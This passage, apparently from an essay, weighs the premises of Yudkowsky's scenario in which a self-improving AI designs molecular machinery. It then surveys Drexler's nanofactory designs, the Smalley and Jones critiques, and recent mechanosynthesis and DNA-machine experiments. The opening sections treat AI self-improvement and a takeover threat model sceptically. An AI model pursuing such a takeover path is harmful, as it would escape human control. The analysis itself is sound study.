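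AI laboratories can improve the model as well, but people there still choose the questions, judge much of the work and pay for the computing. Yudkowsky expected this as one of several intermediate stages, in which progress still depends on human creativity. The rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI had not moved past this stage by mid-2026.

These systems also improve more slowly than in Yudkowsky's default scenario, where the rise to superintelligence might take only hours. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine takes two weeks, and AlphaEvolve's improvements take months to reach the next version of its models. The record supports a limited form of the proposal's first premise, since programs below human level in many respects can already improve parts of their own design. So far it gives little support to the second premise, that these gains will take a single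 program past human level without outside help.

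## What molecular nanotechnology is supposed to be

The proposal's third premise is that a superhuman mind could design molecular machinery and get it built quickly. Nobody has built such machinery, so accounts of what it could do rest on designs and calculations, most of them by Drexler or by people who started from his work.

Today the word "nanotechnology" usually refers more broadly to almost any work with structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, such as the particles in sunscreen, thin coatings on lenses and the features of computer chips. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that looked into Drexler's proposal in the mid-2010s, noted that carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes count as nanotechnology in this broad sense. They fall outside the proposal because they don't let people program the manufacture of large objects.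 Chip factories follow a detailed plan, but they coat and etch whole regions at once without controlling where each atom goes.

Drexler had in mind objects large enough to hold, with nearly every atom where the designer chose to put it. He has also called molecular nanotechnology "atomically precise manufacturing".

### Control by position

Chemists already make molecules in which every atom has its proper place. They mix ingredients whose molecules collide at random, and choose the ingredients and conditions so that mostly the right reactions happen. This gets harder as the product grows, because a large structure has many sites that react in the same way with an incoming molecule. For example, a square of diamond surface a thousandth of a millimetre on each side can hold more than ten million hydrogen atoms, and a dissolved chemical that can remove one of them can remove any of the others.

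Mechanosynthesis means making or breaking chosen chemical bonds by mechanically moving reactive molecules into position. A machine that holds a reactive molecule could bring it to one hydrogen atom and keep it away from the others. To add carbon to a diamond surface, a machine might first press a tool against one hydrogen atom and pull it off, leaving a site that bonds readily. A second tool would then bring a small carbon-containing fragment to that site. If the fragment bonds more strongly to the surface than to the tool, it stays on the surface when the tool withdraws.

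The tool is a molecule, and it holds its load by a chemical bond. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler (2013) warned against picturing the process as tiny fingers picking up atoms. He also told Open Philanthropy that the popular description "atom by atom" was inaccurate, since the machines would handle reactive molecules.

The usual building material in these designs is diamondoid, a family of stiff solids that, like diamond, consist of dense networks of strong bonds. Diamondoid is mostly carbon, but it can include hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen, silicon and other elements. Drexler wanted the machines as well as their products to be stiff, because heat keeps every part of a machine vibrating. In the simplest model, the typical distance σ by which a tip strays from its target is

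σ = √(k_B·T / s)

Here T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and s is the stiffness, the force needed to push the tip aside by a given distance. Suppose a placement fails if the tip strays more than 0.1 nanometres to either side. At room temperature, a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has a σ of 0.02 nanometres and fails about once in a million tries. With a stiffness of 27 newtons per metre, it fails less than once in 10^15 tries. Nearly tripling the stiffness cuts errors more than a billionfold, which is why Drexler's arms are thick and stubby.

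### Why one arm is not enough

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms. A single tip placing one atom per second would need about 1.6 × 10^15 years to build a gram, roughly 100,000 times the age of the universe.

Small arms can work much faster than that. If the tips of two arms move at the same speed, the shorter arm finishes each stroke sooner because its tip has less distance to cover. Drexler compared a human arm with an assembler arm about fifty million times shorter, and calculated that a million strokes a second would be as slow for the small arm as one a minute is for a person. But Phoenix (2003) points out in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that even at a million atoms a second, a single device would take more than a billion years to build a gram of material.

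Building a gram in an hour takes about 14 trillion arms, each placing a million atoms a second. An arm made of ten million atoms would handle its own mass in ten seconds, so all 14 trillion would weigh about three milligrams. The difficulty is making that many arms, and Drexler first proposed doing it with a machine that copies itself.

### The assembler of 1986

The assemblers of *Engines of Creation* would build by mechanosynthesis. Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote Drexler's description of an assembler in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of self-replicating machines. Drexler's assembler is a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads instructions from a molecular tape, much as old computers read punched paper, and sends mechanical signals that move the arm and change its tools. Conveyors bring in molecules for energy and building material. The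 assembler contains about a million atoms, enough for as many as ten thousand moving parts.

Such a machine can't reproduce unless something reads the tape and processes the chemicals. Drexler therefore imagined a larger system, a replicator, with several arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer. He estimated that it would need fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. Handling a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as bacteria take under good conditions.

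The two machines then build two more, and the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, 36 doublings have turned one replicator into 2^36, or about 69 billion. If their atoms are mostly carbon, together they weigh little more than a milligram. They reach a gram less than three hours later, and a tonne about 18 hours after the start. This assumes that every copy works and that the vessel supplies chemicals and energy as fast as the replicators use them, including half a tonne of ingredients for the last doubling.

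In a 1991 version, which Freitas and Merkle also describe, the replicator floats in a liquid but builds each copy inside itself. It uses the finished copy to block the opening while it begins the next, so the liquid never reaches the workspace. Without this protection, highly reactive tools would react with the liquid.

### From replicators to factories

Drexler worked out the physics in detail in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and published a revised version the next year as *Nanosystems*. *Nanosystems* describes manufacturing in a fixed factory. This kind of hypothetical factory, called a nanofactory, would be full of molecular machines that together make products large enough to see and use.

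Freitas and Merkle describe a population of specialized devices that together can make all the parts for another factory, so no single machine in the factory has to be able to copy itself. An arm bolted to the factory floor doesn't need to carry its own computer, tape and chemical plant. Ordinary production also wouldn't require free-floating replicators, which people feared might multiply out of control.

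Drexler narrowed his claims about the products as well. In 1986 he wrote that assemblers could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", though he noted that some possible objects would be beyond them. He later told Open Philanthropy that atomically precise manufacturing did not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. A nanofactory therefore needs reliable reactions for only a limited set of materials, but these must include the materials in its own parts if it is to build another nanofactory.

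*Nanosystems* still includes a minimal assembler as a step towards factories. It floats in a liquid and has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms.

### Inside a nanofactory

The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that might fit on a desk. It would run on electricity and need a cooling system and a supply of simple hydrocarbons, such as natural gas, propane or acetylene, along with small amounts of other elements. The sequence below follows Drexler's 1992 design.

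1. **Sorting.** The feedstock arrives as a solution of small molecules. Rotors with pockets on their rims pick up molecules that fit the pockets, carry them through a wall and push them out on the other side. Several rotors in a row remove more of the impurities. If each lets through one wrong molecule in a thousand, five of them let through about one in 10^15.
2. **Loading the tools.** The machinery lines up the molecules in a known orientation and binds them to tools on a moving belt. Other devices along the belt convert them into the reactive form that the next step requires.
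3. **Placing.** Belts and rollers press each loaded tool against a workpiece, where its load forms a bond. Drexler calls this arrangement a molecular mill. Each station in a mill repeats a single operation, so it can work fast and needs no instructions of its own.
4. **Making blocks.** The mills turn out standard blocks between a tenth of a micrometre and one micrometre across (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). For unusual blocks, a programmable arm can place the fragments instead. The arm in Drexler's design is 100 nanometres long and contains about four million atoms.
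5. **Joining.** Arms fit the blocks together into larger blocks, and larger arms join those, until the factory has a finished product. The full system has ten stages, from molecules to an object about 20 centimetres across.

The last step, called convergent assembly, builds an object with an enormous number of atoms in a few stages. In Drexler's example, robots build a car from a thousand pieces, each of which smaller robots have built from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on. Only ten levels of assembly separate the car from its molecules. Larger robot arms move more slowly, but they carry far more material. Doubling an arm's length roughly doubles the time each movement takes, but the block it carries weighs eight times as much.

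Phoenix, then research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought the 1992 design was too incomplete to judge how hard it would be to build. Drexler had not described the robots that join the blocks or how to control them. Nobody had counted how many different mill stations a self-copying factory would need, and the number might be very large because each station performs only one operation.

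Phoenix therefore replaced the mills with small programmable fabricators, each of which makes one block 200 nanometres wide. A solid diamond block of that size contains about 1.4 billion atoms, so a fabricator placing a million atoms a second would finish it in about 23 minutes. The factory joins eight blocks into one twice as wide and repeats this 18 times to produce a block about five centimetres across. The few thousand fabricators in each module share one computer. Nearly every movement follows a fixed schedule, because sensors and feedback would take up space and make the factory harder to control.

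This is a more complete design for the factory, but it is of no use without a working fabricator, which Phoenix takes for granted. He concludes that once someone has a machine that can build small diamondoid devices from simple molecules, the rest is within reach of ordinary engineering.

### The figures in *Nanosystems*

The numbers below are design calculations, since no such factory or arm exists to measure. The energy figures are Drexler's estimates, as reported in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999).

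| Quantity | Calculated value | In familiar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in placing reactive molecules | about 0.1 nanometres | two-thirds of the length of a carbon bond in diamond |
| Speed of each device | more than 10^6 operations a second | |
| Time to build a 1-kilogram object | under 10^4 seconds | under 2.8 hours |
| Time to double the amount of production equipment | under 10^4 seconds | under 2.8 hours |
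| Errors by a stiff arm | about 1 in 10^15 operations | one in about 30 years of continuous work |
| Energy lost as heat, with simple methods | about 10^8 joules per kilogram | 28 kilowatt-hours |
| Energy lost as heat, with nearly ideal methods | about 10^5 joules per kilogram | 0.03 kilowatt-hours |

Drexler's example factory does somewhat better than the general limits in the table. It weighs about a kilogram and makes a kilogram of product in about an hour. If it can make all its own components, it can also copy itself in about an hour, so one factory would become about a thousand in ten hours.

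An error rate of 1 in 10^15 would still leave about 50 million misplaced atoms in each gram of carbon, so a factory would need spare parts and ways to tolerate failures. Smaller machines need less accuracy. Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler allowed his minimal assembler an error rate of 1 in 10^8. If each of its 20 million atoms takes one operation, about four in five assemblers would have no mistakes. At the same error rate, a device of a billion atoms would have about ten.

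The two energy figures differ by a factor of a thousand because they assume different chemistry. In the simple methods, each reaction releases its energy as heat. A factory making a kilogram an hour would then give off about 28 kilowatts, as much as fourteen large electric room heaters, which is why the designers focus so much on cooling. The low figure requires reactions that run almost reversibly, so the machinery can recover nearly all of the energy as mechanical work.

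In one of Drexler's examples, the factory produces more energy than it uses. It burns the hydrogen in its feedstock and turns the carbon into diamondoid, which makes about 15 megajoules per kilogram available for work. The machinery wastes 3 of those megajoules, leaving a surplus of 12. But this assumes that the machinery wastes about a thirtieth as much energy as the simple methods do, and Merkle noted that nearly all the proposals at the time would waste a lot of energy. Freitas also estimates that joining the finished parts into larger structures would probably take about 13 megajoules per kilogram, which would use up the surplus.

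Drexler calculated his figures using what he calls exploratory engineering. He chose parts whose behaviour he could calculate from known physics, even if nobody knew how to make them, and left generous margins for error. Stiff structures suit this method because they can bend into few shapes, and small errors in the calculated forces barely change their behaviour. He also required energy barriers of at least about 50 times the thermal energy k_B·T between a part's correct state and any wrong one. The chance that heat supplies enough energy at a given moment is then roughly e^-50, or 2 in 10^22.

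By including suitable margins in his calculations, Drexler hoped to show the minimum that such machines could do if someone built them. The calculations give much less guidance on how to build them. A US National Academy of Sciences committee that reviewed his work named no specific flaw in the calculations, according to Open Philanthropy, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates or efficiencies of real systems.

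### The ribosome

Every living cell already contains programmable machines that build molecules. A ribosome reads a strand of messenger RNA three letters at a time. For each group, it accepts a carrier molecule loaded with the matching amino acid, holds that amino acid against the end of a growing protein chain and joins the two. Drexler points out that the ribosome performs all the basic operations his factories need, including positioning reactive building blocks in a programmed order.

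Machinery of this kind can also help to reproduce itself. Ribosomes make the proteins that go into new ribosomes, and a bacterium with enough food can copy all its machinery in about 20 minutes. Anyone who argues that molecular machines in general can't follow instructions, or can't build more of their own kind, has to account for bacteria, which do both.

But the ribosome differs from a nanofactory in ways that matter to the forecast. It works in water, and its loaded carriers arrive by random motion, so it spends much of its time rejecting the wrong ones. It makes one kind of bond between a small set of building blocks. The chain then mostly folds into shape by itself, so the ribosome doesn't place the blocks in their final positions. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second and gets roughly one in every few thousand wrong. Drexler's arm would work about 50,000 times as fast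 and make far fewer than a billionth as many errors.

He also had a biological example for speed in the fastest enzymes, which process almost a million molecules a second, about the rate he assumed for an assembler arm. But each of these enzymes repeats a single reaction and follows no program. Biology offers separate examples of programmed construction and of very high speed, but no example of a machine that combines them, or of one that builds diamondoid.

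### Two ways to begin

One development route begins with hard surfaces and uses a scanning probe microscope, which has a sharp tip that can push or pick up individual atoms. Researchers at IBM used one to spell the company's name in atoms. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle proposed a set of molecular tools that such a microscope would use to build diamond in a very high vacuum. According to *molecular manufacturing*, a diyhpl.us page summarizing the proposal, they also explained how ordinary equipment could make the simplest tips, which could then make the others.

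This route starts with precise positioning and the right material, but very few tips. A microscope would never build a useful amount of diamondoid directly, though it might build the first small machine. Building Drexler's minimal assembler at one atom a second would take about eight months of uninterrupted work. The tip would also need to be extremely reliable, because an error rate of one in a million operations would leave about 20 mistakes in the assembler.

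Drexler preferred to start with biological molecules. In a 1981 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he proposed that people learn to design proteins and use them to build machinery that can position reactive groups with atomic precision. DNA later became another starting material, because strands with suitable sequences stick together and fold into planned shapes. Trillions of copies can form in a test tube at once, so this route has parallel production from the beginning, but the products are soft and usually have to work in water.

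Drexler reasoned backwards in *Nanosystems* to find a way from there to diamondoid, asking at each point what simpler machine could build the one he wanted. In his plan, the first building blocks assemble themselves through random motion, or a microscope with molecular tips puts them together. These blocks form machines that work in a liquid, and those machines build others with a sealed, unreactive interior, where diamondoid construction can begin. Drexler made a similar argument at a US Department of Energy workshop in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (2015). Early positioning devices, he argued, could support a growing range of chemistries and components, and each improvement would widen the choice of materials for the next device.

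The scientists Open Philanthropy interviewed disagreed about where to start. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was more enthusiastic about hard surfaces. Adam Marblestone, a neurotechnology researcher at MIT, and Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, expected more progress from biological materials. But Jones doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones, and Drexler's route depends on that step. Drexler acknowledges that the stiff structures he finds easiest to model will be among the hardest to make.

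## Whether machines can build objects atom by atom

The best-known objection to Drexler's designs came from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of cage-shaped carbon molecules. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in *Scientific American* in September 2001, he wrote that people would "never" see Drexler's nanometre-scale robots. Smalley supported nanotechnology in general. *Engines of Creation* had drawn him into the field, and he campaigned for a national research programme. But he thought the robots were physically impossible, and he feared that talk of their dangers would reduce public support for the programme.

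### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley pictured a robot arm picking up one atom and inserting it into a structure. The electrons that hold atoms together respond to every atom nearby, so the new atom disturbs its neighbours. Smalley argued that to control the result, the robot would need another arm for each neighbour. The arms would all have to fit in a region about one nanometre across, but arms made of atoms are too thick for that. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that the atom would bond to the arm carrying it, so the robot often couldn't release it in the right place.

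In an open letter in 2003, Drexler replied that none of his proposals had ever used the fingers Smalley described. His machines would bring together two reactive molecules, in which bonds to neighbouring atoms would hold each atom in place. If the molecules gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the molecules, their positions or the target. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter that December with three further letters between the two men, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

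Smalley accepted that Drexler wasn't proposing to use fingers, but said the same problem applied to larger building blocks, since each block contains several atoms that might end up in the wrong place. His argument fails as a general proof, because a ribosome and a chemist with a flask can both join amino acids without holding each atom. Stickiness is still a real constraint, because the tool has to release its load and the load has to stay on the workpiece. Designers have to arrange this separately for every reaction.

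### The argument over enzymes and water

Drexler had mentioned that enzymes and ribosomes, like assemblers, don't need fingers. Smalley took this as a concession that an assembler would have something like an enzyme at the end of its arm. Such an assembler, he wrote, would need water and could build only what survives in it. Living things can't make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. If the assembler worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

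Drexler's second letter described a factory with no enzymes, in which conveyors and positioning devices replace the solvent and its random collisions. Holding two molecules in the best alignment for a reaction lets them collide that way more than a trillion times a second. Keeping all other molecules away prevents most side reactions. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could imitate some of what a solvent or an enzyme does.

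Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually not the one you wanted. He doubted that the list of reactions that work reliably this way could be "anything but a very, very short list".

If 20 atoms take part in a reaction, describing their positions takes 60 coordinates. A robot arm directly controls at most six of them, three for the position of its load and three for its orientation. The other 54 depend on how the atoms move towards lower energy. Smalley expected the atoms to end up in the wrong arrangement most of the time, while Drexler expected that designers could find enough cases in which they end up in the right one.

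Smalley was wrong about water. Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had reported in 1984 that a pig enzyme works in organic solvents with hardly any water, even at 100 °C. Manufacturers also grow diamond films and silicon crystals without enzymes or water, for example by letting reactive fragments from a hot gas land on a surface, but nobody chooses where each fragment lands. Experiments would have to show whether a machine could direct such reactions, and how many of them, and in 2003 neither man had any that settled the question.

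### How far a tool wobbles

Richard Jones, the Sheffield physicist who doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones, made a more detailed case than Smalley's. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he listed the points where he thought Drexler's proposals were weak and suggested research on each. One was thermal motion, which keeps every part of a small machine flexing.

The formula for this wobble, σ = √(k_B·T / s), comes from equating two energies. Heat gives a vibrating tool an average stored energy of ½k_B·T in each direction, and bending a tool of stiffness s by a distance x stores ½s·x². At room temperature k_B·T is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules, so a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres. That is roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon-carbon bond, so the tool can reliably reach one atom without hitting its neighbour.

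This refutes the claim that heat makes atomic positioning impossible at room temperature. Jones agreed that Drexler had set out the calculation correctly, but objected that keeping the tip's wobble small is necessary for the machine to work and may not be enough, because everything that supports the tip also shakes.

If the tool sits on an equally flexible mount, the combined stiffness falls to 5 newtons per metre and σ rises to 0.029 nanometres. If a placement fails whenever the tip strays by more than 0.1 nanometres, the failure rate rises from about one in a million to one in 2,000. Jones noted that simulations of the time fixed some atoms of each machine rigidly in space, which no real mount would do. He wanted simulations of fairly complex machines with the mounts free to move.

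The formula also does not cover what the atoms do after they are placed. Suppose a newly placed fragment can slip into a wrong arrangement by crossing an energy barrier of 0.3 electronvolts, and that it makes 10^13 attempts a second, roughly the frequency at which atoms vibrate. The expected number of slips per second is 10^13 · e^(−E/(k_B·T)), where E is the barrier. This is about 90 million a second at room temperature and one every 50 days at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Drexler's rule that barriers should be at least 50 times k_B·T, or 1.3 electronvolts at room temperature, would exclude this fragment from a design, but each such exclusion also leaves fewer usable reactions.

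Jones thinks biology handles heat better than mechanical engineering does. He told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that biological machines assemble themselves and run on the random motion that a mechanical engineer would try to suppress.

### Surfaces, friction and dirt

Jones also doubted that the parts in Drexler's designs would keep their shape. Atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours than atoms inside, and they often shift and form new bonds, which physicists call surface reconstruction. The smaller a part is, the larger the share of its atoms at the surface. About a quarter of the atoms in a diamond cube two nanometres wide lie in its outermost layer, compared with about 5 per cent for a cube ten nanometres wide. Experiments had found that some small diamond clusters are most stable with a coat of graphite-like carbon.

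Designers can prevent much of this by covering the surface with hydrogen, which gives each outer carbon atom something to bond to. A part also doesn't have to be in its most stable form to last. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but a very high energy barrier keeps it from changing into graphite. Jones acknowledged that such parts might survive long enough to be useful, but he wanted quantum-chemical calculations for particular parts, especially those with bent or stretched bonds.

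Friction could make the problem worse by heating the parts. The factories in *Nanosystems* would contain an enormous area of sliding surface, and Drexler expected atomically smooth diamond to slide with very little friction. Jones compared some of Drexler's estimates with a 1992 simulation by Harrison and colleagues and found them much too low. Friction does nearly vanish in some cases. In 2004 Martin Dienwiebel and colleagues measured almost none between a graphite flake and a graphite surface after they rotated the flake so that its atoms no longer lined up with those of the surface. Their experiment did not test whether this holds for millions of loaded diamond bearings running close together.

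Jones found two essential components that had been designed only in outline. One was Drexler's electric motor, which passes charge across a tiny gap. The current falls about tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres of gap, so the spacing must be very precise. The other was the sorting system that lets feedstock into the factory while keeping out water and oxygen, either of which could damage the reactive tools.

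If the sorting worked as designed, it would probably be good enough. A kilogram of acetylene contains about 2 × 10^25 molecules, so an impurity rate of one in 10^15 would let in about 23 billion unwanted ones. A factory that used up the kilogram in an hour would need roughly 14 million billion working sites, and each site would meet an impurity about once in 70 years. Jones objected that nobody had designed a rigid pump that sorts so well. The pumps in cell membranes are flexible and make many more mistakes.

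Freitas and Merkle answered a later article by Jones with *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), in which they called several of his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". That description is fair, since none of the six challenges is a proof of impossibility. But by using it, Freitas and Merkle also conceded that some essential parts of the machine still lacked working designs.

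### What a microscopist wanted to know

Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist, moves atoms with scanning probe microscopes. In late 2004 he wrote an eight-page critique of a scheme by Freitas for making a diamond-building tool, and Jones published the critique under the heading *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* Chris Phoenix replied, and he and Moriarty continued to correspond into January 2005.

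Much of the discussion concerned what surface physics would allow at each step. For example, after a machine strips the hydrogen from a site, the bare site may rearrange before the next block of material arrives. A microscope tip that has touched a surface can also end in an unknown arrangement of atoms, so an experimenter may know exactly where the tip is but not what chemical is on its end.

Jones complained that supporters tended to answer each difficulty by proposing to try something else, and that every system they discarded took them further from a machine that could build anything chemistry allows. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute replied that builders would have few materials at first and more as their machines improved. Engineers routinely try other materials, but the detailed calculations for diamond do not apply to its replacement.

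Moriarty's disagreement with Drexler was narrower than it looked. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he praised the "careful and clever choice" of materials in *Nanosystems* but did not see why anyone thought the method would extend to nearly all the elements. But a nanofactory needs only enough reliable reactions to make its own parts and some useful products.

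In 2008 a British research council gave Moriarty £1.53 million over five years to attempt diamond mechanosynthesis in the laboratory. His group later published work on silicon, including a 2012 study of how the state of the microscope's tip affects its images. No group appears to have published an experiment that builds a diamond structure by mechanosynthesis.

### Nine tools on paper

Freitas and Merkle tried to determine by computation whether a short list of molecular tools could build diamond. Their 2008 toolset consists of nine tools made only of carbon, germanium and hydrogen. Of the three main tools, one removes a hydrogen atom, one adds a hydrogen atom, and one places a pair of carbon atoms. The other six prepare and recharge them. In theory, the nine tools could build diamond surfaces, graphene and copies of themselves from four simple gases.

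The calculations covered 65 reaction sequences with 328 steps in total, and 354 ways a step might go wrong. Before publication, Freitas told the Lifeboat Foundation that this would be the first complete set of diamond-building reactions to include an analysis of all plausible side reactions. The published paper predicted high reliability at 80 kelvin and moderate reliability at room temperature.

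A list this long is a serious reply to Smalley, but it consists of predictions for small clusters of atoms. The temperatures also matter, because the factories in *Nanosystems* would run at room temperature or above.

Congress had meanwhile asked for an official opinion on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The National Academy of Sciences committee answered in *A Matter of Size* (2006), the US National Research Council's review of the federal nanotechnology programme. The committee judged the speeds and error rates of real molecular manufacturing systems unpredictable. It also declined to predict what range of reactions these systems could carry out or which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could conduct experiments and connect them to the theoretical models.

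### Moving single atoms

In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho of Cornell University formed individual chemical bonds with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which passes a small electric current between a sharp tip and a surface. They put iron atoms and carbon monoxide molecules on silver at 13 kelvin. They lifted one carbon monoxide molecule with the tip, moved it over an iron atom and released it, and the two bonded. Then they added a second molecule to the same atom. They confirmed the bonds by measuring each product's vibrations.

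Lee and Ho used electric current to move the molecule. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka broke and formed bonds with mechanical force alone, applying no voltage. Using an atomic force microscope, which senses the force between its tip and a surface, they pressed gently on one chosen silicon atom at low temperature until it came out of the surface. They also placed a single atom in a vacancy they had made.

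In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues extended this to a pattern, working at room temperature. They pressed a silicon-carrying tip against a layer of tin atoms on silicon, and a silicon atom from the tip changed places with a tin atom on the surface. They wrote the letters "Si" with 12 silicon atoms in about an hour and a half, or about one atom every seven and a half minutes.

These results rule out the strongest version of the sticky fingers argument, because tips did release atoms where the experimenters wanted them. But the atoms went into sites that already existed in the crystal, and the patterns were flat.

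The most developed technique uses a microscope to control where a gas reacts with a silicon surface. Researchers cover the surface with hydrogen, then use electrons from the microscope's tip to knock off chosen hydrogen atoms. The gas molecules react only at the bare spots, but they still arrive in random orientations. In 2012 Michelle Simmons's group in Sydney used this method to make a transistor around a single phosphorus atom, and other groups have since used it for quantum devices. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have achieved truly atomic precision with only a few elements and starting molecules, including phosphorus and arsenic.

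### Turning the microscope round

Barrera and colleagues work at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company fund it, and Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on its papers. Since December 2025 the company has released results from the closest tests so far of the kind of chemistry Drexler described.

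Its method addresses Moriarty's problem of the unknown tip by swapping the roles of tip and sample. The moving part is a silicon chip with a flat, clean patch of crystal at its end, where the building takes place. Tall molecules are scattered on the opposite surface, and each one serves as both a sharp tip for viewing the chip and a tool for changing it. Chemists make these molecules in bulk, so the experimenters know their structure.

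Each molecule has a rigid cage at its centre, like a tiny piece of diamond with one carbon atom replaced by germanium. Three legs attach the cage to the surface. A pair of carbon atoms sticks out at the top, with an iodine atom as a protective cap.

1. The microscope images the building site through one molecule, and the experimenters choose a target.
2. They raise the voltage until the iodine comes off, which leaves the carbon pair highly reactive.
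3. They line up the target with the carbon pair, set the voltage to zero, bring the chip closer and pull it back.
4. They image the site again. If nothing has changed, they repeat the approach 0.05 nanometres deeper.
5. When the image changes, they move to an unused molecule and check the result with that.

Barrera and colleagues used this method to remove single hydrogen atoms. When the surfaces are far apart, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps the hydrogen on the silicon. Bringing the surfaces together lowers the barrier until it disappears, and the hydrogen moves to the carbon pair because its energy is about 2 electronvolts lower there. The experimenters moved the chip along a single line, and the other atoms shifted into position without being guided. Smalley had said that simple mechanical motion could not produce precise chemistry, but here it worked in 27 of 28 trials.

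Adding material is harder because the carbon pair has to leave the tool. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make room for one carbon pair. They placed pairs at sites prepared this way, then added a second pair at some of them to make chains of four carbon atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon, where the tool sometimes left its carbon pair on the chip and sometimes pulled out a silicon atom instead.

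| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Lengthen one of the two pairs to four carbons | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Lengthen the other | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
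| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 (100%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 (100%) |

Smalley's prediction that most reactions would be the wrong ones was nearly right on bare silicon, where the tool did what the team wanted about half the time. Preparing the site raised the success rate to 93 per cent. To make a tool that only removed silicon, Blue and colleagues shortened the legs and replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly. These changes support Drexler's reply that designers can change the reactants or the conditions when a reaction goes wrong.

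The results also give some reason for caution about computed toolsets. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon pair bonded slightly less strongly to the silicon (5.14 electronvolts) than to the tool (5.20 electronvolts). On those figures alone, the pair should have stayed on the tool, but in the experiment it nearly always ended up on the chip. The team warned that the two energies were too close to distinguish with its simplified model. A designer who relied on such a calculation might still have rejected a reaction that works.

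The largest carbon pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. The team also built two four-carbon chains side by side. Multiplying the success rates of the four steps involved gives about a 70 per cent chance of building them without a mistake. Both ends of each chain are bonded to the silicon, so these structures hardly rise above the surface. Nobody has yet used the method to build a solid object or a moving part.

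The evidence comes from one company, which has filed patents on the work and does not make its full data public. The papers are preprints, released before they had passed peer review. The team identifies its products mainly by comparing microscope images with simulations. Company researchers also made some of the same carbon structures on silicon by a different method (*Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, 2026), which is a useful check on the images, though a check by a laboratory with no stake in the company would be better.

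### Machines that work in a flask

Other chemists have built machines that work in liquid, without a microscope. In 2013 Bartosz Lewandowski, David Leigh and colleagues at the University of Manchester described a molecular ring threaded on a rod. Three amino acids sit along the rod and block the ring's path. The ring has a reactive arm that picks up each amino acid in turn and adds it to a growing chain, which lets the ring move on to the next. The order of amino acids on the rod therefore determines their order in the chain, much as messenger RNA determines the order in which a ribosome joins amino acids.

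About 10^18 of these machines working at once produced a few milligrams of the intended peptide, a short chain of amino acids. Each machine took around 12 hours to add each amino acid, nearly a million times slower than a bacterial ribosome. Each machine could make only one chain because the process used up its rod.

DNA machines have come closest to copying themselves. Xiaojin He and colleagues reported in 2017 making flat rafts of folded DNA that line up matching rafts beside them. Ultraviolet light joins the new rafts into a copy, and heat separates the copy from the original. After 24 cycles of light and heat, one starting pattern had become more than seven million, an average growth of 93 per cent per cycle. The experimenters supplied the finished rafts, so the system copied only their arrangement.

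In 2023 Feng Zhou and colleagues described a DNA robot about 100 nanometres across that picks up parts, folds to bring them together, holds them while light joins them, and lets go. It can also make copies of itself from DNA parts that people supply. In 2022 Anna-Katharina Pumm and colleagues had built a DNA motor that turns in one direction in an alternating electric field. Protein designers have made matching axles and rings that assemble themselves, but the parts only drift back and forth at random.

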